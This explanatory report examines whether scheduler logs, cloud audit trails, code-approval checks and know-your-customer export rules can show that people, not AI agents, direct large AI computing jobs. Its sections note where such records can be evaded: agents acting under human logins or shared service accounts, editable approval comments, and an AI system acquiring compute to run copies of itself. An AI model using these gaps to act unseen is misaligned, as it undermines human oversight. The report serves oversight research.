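# Records of who starts and approves large computing jobs, as evidence of human direction

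## Why look at who starts and approves large computing jobs?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run their systems on large numbers of specialised chips, which they own or rent. Each large job on those chips leaves records such as a budget, a reservation, a login, an approval and an invoice. Firms keep these records mainly to control costs and secure their systems. The records could also be evidence of whether people still decide what the computing is for, or whether AI systems have begun to decide this while people still own the machines and pay the bills.

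### Compute, chips and clusters

Compute is computing power. One way to measure it is to count arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that it takes. Another way is to count time on the hardware: one chip in use for one hour makes one chip-hour. A simple product links the two measures:

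total FLOP = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed the job reaches

The last factor varies with the kind of work. Long training runs keep the hardware busy more consistently than experiments do, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, so the same money can buy fewer operations when it goes on experiments. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.)

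Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which carry out many operations at once. A cluster is a group of these chips connected by a fast network, so that hundreds or thousands can work on one job. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit arithmetic. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

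Computing use is appealing to study partly because it can be totalled. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out that computing hardware is a physical good that outsiders can identify, count and track, and that hardware in use by one person is unavailable to others. Researchers' skill, by contrast, is very hard to quantify.

AI developers use compute mainly for training, experiments and serving users. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. Experiments test ideas, and include the "derisking runs" that prepare for a big training run. Serving users, or inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users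 and half for research and development. The final training runs that produce released models took only a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the three companies Epoch AI examined, so most decisions about research compute are decisions about experiments.

Many developers rent the chips they use from cloud providers, which build data centres and sell capacity by the hour or under long contracts. According to Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little compute.

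### One job, from budget to bill

Many separate decisions can lie behind one job. In an invented example, a developer called Alder rents chips from a cloud provider called Birch. Alder's data team wants to compare two mixtures of training data before the company commits to a longer run. The comparison needs 1,024 H100 chips for a week, or 172,032 chip-hours. If each chip could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the job reached 40% of that speed, it would use about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

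In March, Alder's heads of research and finance divide the next quarter's compute among the teams and give the data team 600,000 chip-hours. A team member reserves 1,024 chips for the second week of April, under a contract that Alder signed with Birch a year earlier. That Monday, an engineer submits the workload, a file that specifies the code, the data, the number of chips and the internal account to charge. Alder's rules require a research manager's consent for any job above 100,000 chip-hours, so the job waits until the manager reads and approves the request. A scheduler, the program that matches waiting jobs to free chips, then starts the run. On Wednesday a chip fails, and the scheduler restarts the job from its last saved state. At the end of the month, Birch bills Alder for the chip-hours on an invoice that doesn't include the question about data mixtures.

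Five roles are at work here, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

| Role | What the role settles | Who fills it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Which customers get the hardware, and on what terms | Birch |
| Paying customer | Whose contract and money stand behind the job | Alder |
| Allocator of the budget | How much compute each team or purpose receives | Heads of research and finance |
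| Initiator | Which workload goes forward, with what code and data | The engineer |
| Approver | Whether that workload may run | The research manager |

Other arrangements are common. In a two-person start-up, the founder who signs the cloud contract may also set the budget, submit the job and approve it. Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous stock of chips and decides how many the laboratory gets.

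A data centre's owner and its customer can also be rivals. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, leased a data centre named Colossus 1, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to its competitor Anthropic. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract contains such a clause. The lease has a base term of 180 days, after which it can be cancelled at 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre controls the application of AI. That seems too strong, because although the owner can end all of a customer's jobs, the customer still chooses which jobs to run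 from day to day.

Whoever allocates compute is easy to overlook because the work happens in internal budgets. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI far more capable than people, it promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this and got far less through the regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The public promise was therefore a very poor guide to how much compute the team used.

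Programs can fill some of these roles too. Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks, comes up with the comparison of data mixtures and submits it. A second program then approves every job that fits within the budget. Birch still owns the chips, Alder still pays, and the invoice is the same.

### Owning compute and deciding its use

The two versions of the Alder job have the same owners and costs, but a person chose the work in one and a program chose it in the other. Records of who allocated, submitted and approved the work might show this difference, which ownership statistics cannot, and that is the main reason to study them.

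*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the worry behind this question. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also follow existing incentives more effectively than people do, including incentives that are bad for people. Losses of influence in one domain then spread to others, as when economic power is used to buy political influence, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. In the milder version, people keep their wealth but lose their part in economic decisions, and almost all activity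 might eventually go towards AI operations, such as vast computing infrastructure running calculations that no person understands or needs.

Davidson (2025) raises a serious objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson argues that even if human labour loses its value, people will still own the capital, and AI systems that do what their owners want can invest it for them. Competition does not require AI systems to own anything. So unless the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its owners do not share, a great concentration of wealth and power among a few people is likely, and much more likely than humans losing their influence altogether. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, given how flawed human decisions are.

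Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that an institution can collect income in someone's name while that person has little say over it. The British tax authority, for example, is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter replied that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it, rather than quietly and gradually. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives another precedent, the landed aristocracy that owned nearly all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, so the case shows that owners can lose power, but not whether humans as a whole can.

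The objection is strong on who receives the income but weaker on who decides, since Davidson expects people to do almost none of the deciding and relies on the AI to decide in their interest. Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond to problems as they emerge, which requires somebody to watch for them. Kulveit and colleagues call for measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of "unsupervised AI spending". Large computing jobs are a narrow part of that spending, but they are convenient to measure because they can be counted and many pass through a budget and an approval step that somebody has already recorded.

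### What counts as human direction

Human direction here means the extent to which people's own choices determine how compute is used. It is narrower than control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Human direction mainly concerns setting goals, so a developer whose experiments all fail may fully direct its compute but have little control over its results.

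The phrase about foregone conclusions suggests testing whether the chips would have done something else if the people involved had chosen otherwise. In the Alder example, a refusal by the research manager would have freed 1,024 chips for another team's work. Evidence for human direction is evidence that people's choices affect what the chips do. It includes a purpose that a person picked from real alternatives before the job ran, requests that managers turned down or changed, and budgets that moved after people changed their minds. Evidence against it would be workloads that stay the same whatever people decide, or purposes that originate with a program and serve no goal that any person set. A human name on a contract or login proves little by itself. A recorded click of approval also proves little, since people can approve things without deciding anything.

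Delegation is not by itself evidence against human direction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate many decisions and still keep the right to make the important ones, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Some delegation is also unavoidable at the scale of the largest developers. The Alder job would use about 0.06% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If half of that capacity serves users, the other half could run about 850 such jobs at once, too many for any executive to weigh each one.

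The level of the decision matters because, as Chin and colleagues observe, losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Suppose Alder's managers give an agent 172,032 chip-hours and tell it to find a better data mixture, and the agent designs and submits forty small experiments. The budget is a standing authorisation, meaning permission given in advance for many jobs. The managers decided the purpose and the amount of computing, and the agent decided the rest. If the agent also proposed the goal, and the budget renewed itself each quarter without anyone looking at it, there would be little human direction at either level.

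"Human direction" describes who is choosing, not how well they choose, so none of this makes it good in itself. If Davidson is right about aligned AI, decisions could improve even as human direction declines.

It also matters which people make the decisions. In Chin and colleagues' account, control is always relative to someone, so one group can have it where another has lost it. Everyone who made a decision about the Alder job worked for Alder. If a few dozen executives and officials directed nearly all compute, the records would be full of human names, but this would also be the concentrated world that Davidson expects. Compute use is already somewhat concentrated. By the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates, the five developers it compared used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two-fifths of the world total that The Decoder reported a few days later.

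Many people do direct some of the computing, mostly the part that serves users. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and their requests determine from minute to minute what a large part of its chips work on. Those users have no comparable say over the research half, or over how the company divides its computing between research and serving users.

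## What do a data centre's own logs say about who started a job?

When Alder's engineer submits the data-mixture job, the cluster's software automatically logs it. Such logs are good evidence of which login submitted a job and how many chips it requested. They are much weaker evidence of who wanted the job, especially when one program submits it on behalf of another.

### What a scheduler records

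Many research clusters use Slurm, a free scheduler maintained by the company SchedMD. The manual page for its accounting command, *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields for each job. Most describe technical details such as memory and energy use, but a few concern the job's origin. "User" is the login name under which the job ran. "Submit" is when the job was submitted, "ReqTRES" is the hardware it requested, and "AllocTRES" is the hardware it received. "SubmitLine" is the full command that launched it.

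The Slurm manual distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, defines an "account" as a bank account to which jobs charge their use, though the word is easy to misread as a person's login. Accounts can be nested, so physics and chemistry accounts can both sit within a science account. The account field therefore connects a job to a budget, and through the budget to whoever set it.

None of the fields is meant to record who approved a job. A company that requires consent for large jobs, as Alder does, has to keep the approvals in another system or type them into a free-text field such as "Comment". Slurm stores comments only if an administrator has turned this on, and people with the right permissions can change them afterwards. The command they use can also change resource counts, according to the copy of the manual from Arch Linux, another version of Linux. The closest field to a record of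 approval is "Reason", which keeps the last cause of a delay other than priority or a shortage of hardware. If Alder's manager approved jobs by releasing a hold, the hold might appear there, but the manager's name would not.

### Cluster and cloud audit logs

Kubernetes, another common system for running workloads, handles each new job as a request to a central server. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists "who initiated it?" among the questions its audit log helps administrators answer. According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, each event contains the authenticated login, the action, the object affected and the time.

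Another field records impersonation, which lets one login make requests as another if it has permission. Suppose Alder's engineers launch jobs from an internal web page that has its own login, job-portal, and impersonates whichever engineer is using it. Both names then appear in the event. Elastic's *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity*, a security company's guide for investigators, treats the impersonating login as the real actor and advises checking whether it had permission to impersonate the other. The event is good evidence that job-portal sent the request, but it shows that the engineer asked for it only if the portal identified its user correctly.

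The cluster's administrators write a policy that sets how much the log records. The default level is None, so an event may be missing only because nobody turned logging on. At a basic level, the log would show that job-portal created a job but omit the contents of the request, including the 1,024 chips. Even if the log includes the full request, it is the version from before the cluster's admission checks, which can alter it. The plugins that run these checks can attach notes to the event, and a company could use such a note to record who approved the job.

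Cloud providers keep their own logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses CloudTrail to record requests to its services, such as a request to start a group of machines. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains how an entry identifies the requester. In the simplest case, the entry names a user, but many requests come from an "assumed role", a set of permissions that a person or program borrows for a limited session. The entry then gives the role, a name for the session, the time when the session's credentials were issued and whether the login used a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A second factor suggests that a person was present at login, but a program could have made every later request in the session. Other fields can name an AWS service that made the request, such as automatic scaling, or identify the employee on whose behalf a request was made.

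Shared roles make it hard to tell which person made a request. AWS partly addresses this with source identity, a short text, usually a username, that the caller supplies when taking on a role. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change the text during the session and that it carries over when one role is used to take on another, so the last request in a chain can still contain the name given at the start. But administrators have to require source identity, AWS does not control the text, and CloudTrail leaves it out when an AWS service acts for a company's employee.

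The cloud log also covers only the provider's own services. A customer who rents machines for a year might start them once and then run thousands of jobs through its own copy of Slurm. The provider would have a record of the machines starting, and may have checked the customer's identity when the contract began, but only the customer would have records of what the machines were used for.

### Why the initiator is often a service account

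A service account is a login that belongs to a program. These accounts are common in the initiator field because people seldom send requests straight to a cluster. They click a button on a portal, save a change to some code, or schedule a nightly job, and a program sends the request. Companies have good reason to prefer this, since a nightly job can keep running after the engineer who set it up leaves, and a program's login can have narrower permissions than a person's.

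According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, every job on Borg, the system that runs Google's clusters, runs under a service identity, which several jobs can share. The job's identity is therefore separate from that of the employee who deployed it. The Kubernetes audit log records actions by the cluster's control software as well as by people, and one request from an engineer can set off many of these software actions.

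When a log shows a service account, a person may have chosen the job a minute earlier, or no person may have chosen it at all. Human names are also ambiguous, because an AI agent working inside an engineer's login session sends its requests under the engineer's name. Counting human logins would therefore miss decisions that people made through portals, and would wrongly attribute some agents' decisions to the people whose names they used.

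*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs. If a team did the same on a computing cluster, the logs would list the jobs under one login, with no way to tell which ones the agent had started.

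A successful request also shows only that the login was able to make it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, distinguishes the capability to do something from the authority to do it, and warns that the two merge in automated systems that lack explicit controls. If job-portal can start any job of any size, an entry under its name is not evidence that anyone authorised that job.

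### Tracing a job through a chain of agents

Suppose again that an agent has a budget from Alder's research manager to find a better data mixture. This time it starts a sub-agent to study one mixture, and the sub-agent submits a job through a shared service account. Slurm records the service account. To trace the job back to the manager, an investigator needs a record of each handover and an identifier that connects the records.

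| Step | What the log needs to contain |
|---|---|
| The manager authorises the agent | The manager's verified login, the agent's own identifier, the instruction in the manager's words, the limits on chip-hours and time, and a number for this grant of authority |
| The agent starts the sub-agent | Both agents' identifiers, the grant number, the task that the agent set, and the permissions that it passed on |
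| The sub-agent submits the job | The sub-agent's identifier, the grant number, the version of the code, and the job number that Slurm returned |
| Slurm runs the job | The job number, the hardware used, and the grant number in a field that neither agent can edit |

If one of these records is missing, the job can't be traced back past that point. If agents can rewrite the logs, the job may be traced to the wrong source. The instruction and the task are especially useful as evidence of human direction, because comparing them shows how much of the job's purpose came from the manager and how much the agent added. A log of only logins and permissions could link the job to the manager without showing what the manager had asked for.

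Existing standards cover part of this. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act with a user's permission by presenting a token, a small piece of data that states what the program may do. In an "on behalf of" arrangement, the token can identify both the user and the program acting for them. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that this works for one handover, but that identity and accountability can fragment when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls on agent C.

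An OAuth extension called Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, lets a token list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one, so it can describe a chain of any length. However, the extension treats those earlier names as information only, and a service that receives the token might not log them. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 would cover the start of the chain by asking the user to consent to a particular agent and putting the identities of both the user and the agent in the token.

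In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on agents inside organisations in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would include agents that develop and deploy software but exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. NIST asked how to delegate authority to an agent, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action, and how to log an agent's actions and intent so that nobody can tamper with the record. These open questions correspond closely to the steps in the table.

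The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI), still describes a potential project whose scope is undecided. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a related login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed answers from identity systems than they can yet get. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by the middle of the year. Researchers have proposed designs. One framework, by Tobin South and colleagues and presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lets people limit what their agents may do while keeping a clear chain of accountability.

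NIST has also argued that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". This wording allows the chain of identities to end at a program. That may be enough for a security team, which then knows what to shut down, but the chain has to reach a person to be evidence of human direction.

### Systems that refuse unapproved software

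Most logs describe jobs that the cluster has already accepted. Some clusters also refuse to run software that lacks approval, which makes a person's consent a condition of the job. Google (2019) described such a check, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a way to reduce insider risk, meaning harm by an employee or by someone using an employee's login. Google's fuller account, last updated in May 2024, sets out how software normally reaches the clusters:

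1. An engineer writes or changes some code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. An isolated system builds the program from that code. It signs a certificate that lists the sources and includes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the finished program.
3. An employee or a service asks Borg to run the program under a particular service identity.
4. Borg's controller compares the job with a policy that the owners of the service wrote. If the job complies, the controller issues the credentials it needs and starts it.

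The comparison in the fourth step happens even if whoever made the request has permission to deploy jobs. Another process checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. In an emergency, a developer can override the block but must write a justification. Google's system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service identity.

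By default, the approval covers both the code and the configuration, so nobody can change the program's settings at launch without a review. The approval is evidence of human choice about the software, because a reviewer who refuses can keep the code off the cluster, though it doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code. But the policy covers only where the code came from and whether it was reviewed, not what a run is for or whether the result justifies the chips it uses. A reviewer may notice the size of a job if the configuration includes it, but Borg applies quotas separately, when it schedules the job. One approval can also cover many runs. If a colleague approves a training program in January, a service could launch it every night in April without anyone making a new decision.

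Under the exceptions, development jobs that don't touch sensitive data can run with fewer controls, and services without access to such data can have looser policies or turn the check off. Google also says human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, and uses other controls for it. The approval is therefore likely to be weakest as evidence of human direction when the job is an experiment, and experiments seem to use most research compute.

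### One log entry, field by field

The invented Slurm entry below is for Alder's data-mixture job, launched through the internal portal. The values are simplified.

| Field | Value | What a reader may infer about human choice |
|---|---|---|
| User | job-portal | A program sent the request. A person or an agent could have asked it to. |
| Account | data-team | The data team's budget paid. If people set that budget, they chose how much computing the team could use, but not necessarily this job. |
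| Submit | Wednesday 15 April, 03:22 | Almost nothing. Slurm resets this time when it puts a job back in the queue, as it did here after a chip failed. |
| Restarts | 1 | The job ran again after the failure, and nobody needed to decide that it should. |
| ReqTRES | 1,024 GPUs | A week on this many chips exceeds Alder's limit, so the job needed a manager's consent. The field does not show that the manager gave it. |
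| Reservation | data-april | Chips were set aside for this work, which suggests planning. The entry does not include the name of whoever reserved them. |
| SubmitLine | Run compare_mixtures with settings file 7 | The job's purpose is fairly clear from the file name. Who thought of the comparison is not. |
| WCKey | mixture-study | This is a free label for grouping jobs. The portal may have filled it in automatically. |
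| Comment | Approved by research manager | This looks like the best evidence of human choice and is among the weakest, since the portal could have added it and someone could have edited it later. |
| State | Completed | Nobody cancelled the job. People may have wanted it to finish, or may not have known that it was running. |

The engineer could have chosen the comparison on Monday morning, and the manager could have read the request before approving it. But the entry would also fit if an agent proposed the comparison, the portal accepted it because it was within budget, and the comment came from a template.

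Alder could find out which is true from other records. Slurm can show the entry from before the restart, with Monday's submission time. The portal's log for that minute should contain the login of whoever used it. A request in the approval system should show when the manager responded and whether they changed anything. If the portal's log contains an agent's identifier instead, the next record to look for is the instruction the agent was given.

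Slurm can also show the user ID of whoever cancelled a job. If that ID belongs to the research manager, and the chips went to another team the same afternoon, the entry is better evidence that a person was directing the computing than any field in the record of a completed job.

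## What do know-your-customer rules for cloud providers reveal?

The reasons for the data-mixture job and the name of the manager who approved it stay in Alder's logs, but Birch can find out who Alder is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a business to identify its customers, check their identities and keep records of them. The United States has been trying to extend these rules to computing since 2021. Its fullest proposal has not become law, but a narrower rule took effect in November 2026. That rule depends mostly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

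### The first order and an early design

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to make American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify and record who opens accounts with them. IaaS means renting out computing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The order targeted hackers who work from rented machines. More than two years later, as Egan and Heim noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), American providers still did not have to verify a customer's identity before supplying advanced AI chips.

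Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for very large users only. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert each customer's bill into an estimate of total operations. The checks would start at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of the time, and would have covered only a handful of models. A provider would receive warnings as a customer approached the threshold, for example at 50% and 80% of it. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

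Above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and board members. It would also collect the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company. It would check these details against official registers and keep a record of which customers it supplied and which it refused. The provider would report to the government any customer who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Possible grounds included being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, and requesting far more compute than the leading models needed.

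The part of the design that bears directly on human direction is the broad description the customer would give of what the compute was for. The provider would look for use that didn't match it, such as training on chips rented to serve users. Egan and Heim accept that such descriptions are hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Even an honest description would probably be as general as "model development", because the customer gives it when signing a contract that may cover thousands of later jobs.

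In a footnote, Egan and Heim also raise the possibility of an AI system trying to obtain more compute for itself, for instance to run copies of itself. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity would make this harder, but would not affect an agent working inside a legitimate company's account.

### What the Department of Commerce proposed in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added two requirements to an earlier order: reports on foreign customers who train large models, and identity checks by foreign resellers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) combines the two orders. It would require every American IaaS provider to have a written customer identification programme.

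The provider would first have to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. If they are all American, none of the other duties would apply, however much compute the customer rented. For a foreign customer, or an American one with a foreign beneficial owner, the provider would collect the following.

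| Kind of information | When the account opens | When the customer trains a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, all business names, and the jurisdiction where the company was formed | The same |
| Owners | Names of the beneficial owners | The same, including the ultimate beneficial owner |
| Place | Address, and the locations from which the customer will use the service | Address, and the locations "from which the training request originates" |
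| Payment | Card number, account number, cryptocurrency wallet or other source | The same |
| Contact and access | Email, telephone, and the internet addresses behind each login or administrative action, with date and time | The same |
| The work itself | Nothing | Estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, model of the main chips, security practices, and serious breaches in the past four years |

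The provider would have to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, using documents, other methods or both. It would need a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. If it couldn't form that belief, its programme would have to set out when to refuse the account, when to allow restricted use while it tried to verify the customer, and when to close the account. It would keep the records, including how it resolved any discrepancies, for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners.

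The proposal also covers resellers. Suppose Birch is American and sells capacity to a foreign company, Cedar, which rents it to Alder. Cedar would run the checks on Alder. Birch would have to make sure that Cedar had a written programme, certify it to Commerce every year and hand over a copy within ten days of a request. If Birch knew that Cedar had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. But these duties mostly concern Cedar's procedures, and the file on Alder would stay with Cedar. Cedar would not routinely have to give Birch Alder's name unless Alder trained a model large enough to report.

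Those reports were the part of the proposal aimed at AI. A provider would have 15 days to file one after learning that a foreign person's transaction could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A reseller would report to its provider, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later, though the 2023 order had used an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 400 times the size of the data-mixture job. If an American company invested in a foreign one by giving it computing credits, the investment would also be reportable when the American company had reason to believe the credits would pay for such a model.

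Even this fuller report has no field for why the customer wanted the model, or who proposed or approved it. The closest it comes to identifying who made the request is recording where it came from. That could locate an office, but it would not show whether an engineer or a program there made the request.

The proposal has not become law. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed, in an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports.

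### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The KYC duties now in force come from export control. For years, the United States required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China but not to rent them to Chinese companies from a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

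The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun to narrow the gap before November. In January 2026, it set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS also requires applicants to list remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

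The broader rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its central provision, 15 CFR 744.24, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). China is the most important of these countries for AI. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

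The rule therefore makes ownership the main thing to find out. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must find out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. A customer's own address shows little about this. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, on earlier BIS guidance, concluded that exporters need to identify a customer's parent and its headquarters before shipping anything.

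The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents a large share of them to a company with a Chinese parent, that change can require a licence. This applies even if whoever holds the chips took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supplied such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue, or they face future export restrictions. BIS will review applications case by case.

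A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, are exempt from the data-centre provision because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the chips do as well as on who rents them. A company could recommend videos and train language models on the same hardware, so to rely on the exemption, the data centre would need evidence about the workload, which passports and share registers don't contain. The customer's assurance might be the only evidence available, unless the provider looked at usage patterns or the customer shared its logs.

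### How many chips is 12,000,000?

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), added up across a data centre or a group of linked ones. TPP is a measure that export controls use to compare chips. In simplified form:

TPP of a chip = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, not counting the shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the figure in some advertisements. Its TPP rating is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. As a check, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on an earlier chip rule, equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each, which would put the threshold at about 760 GPUs. Nvidia's newer B200 has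 a rating of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold.

Alder's 1,024 H100s add up to about 16.2 million TPP. If Alder had a parent company in Shanghai, this job alone would exceed the threshold above which a licence is required.

The rule's threshold is based on capacity, while Egan and Heim's is based on the operations a customer accumulates. A customer with 700 H100s stays below 12,000,000 TPP whether it keeps them for a day or for five years. At the speed assumed for the Alder job, 758 H100s could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, enough for roughly forty jobs of Alder's size. The rule therefore covers capacity far below what the largest training runs use and within the range of ordinary research.

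The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If ten centres without such links each supplied 700 H100s to the same company, each would seem to remain under the limit, although the company would have 7,000 chips in total. Separate sites are poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but they are much less of a handicap for many small, independent experiments.

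### Do the checks find the real party?

A cloud customer's name does not always reveal who owns it. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale, a British cloud company, rented more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

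Nscale may have known who owned its customer and left the name out of its filings, so the case doesn't show that it failed to check. It does show that a public record can be accurate about the contracting company and still omit the most important fact about it, its owner. By the calculation above, 2,000 B200s amount to about 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold. Under the rule, the search for an ultimate parent should lead from Spring to ByteDance, but it would not identify whoever at either company decided what to run.

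The case of Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, is less clear. It is under investigation over suspected violations of chip export controls, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The new rule doesn't name Megaspeed as a reason for the change. But the investigation suggests how hard it can be to establish who has the chips, and on whose behalf they are used, after they leave the factory.

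Banks have the longest experience with such checks, and their record is mixed. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress eventually made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

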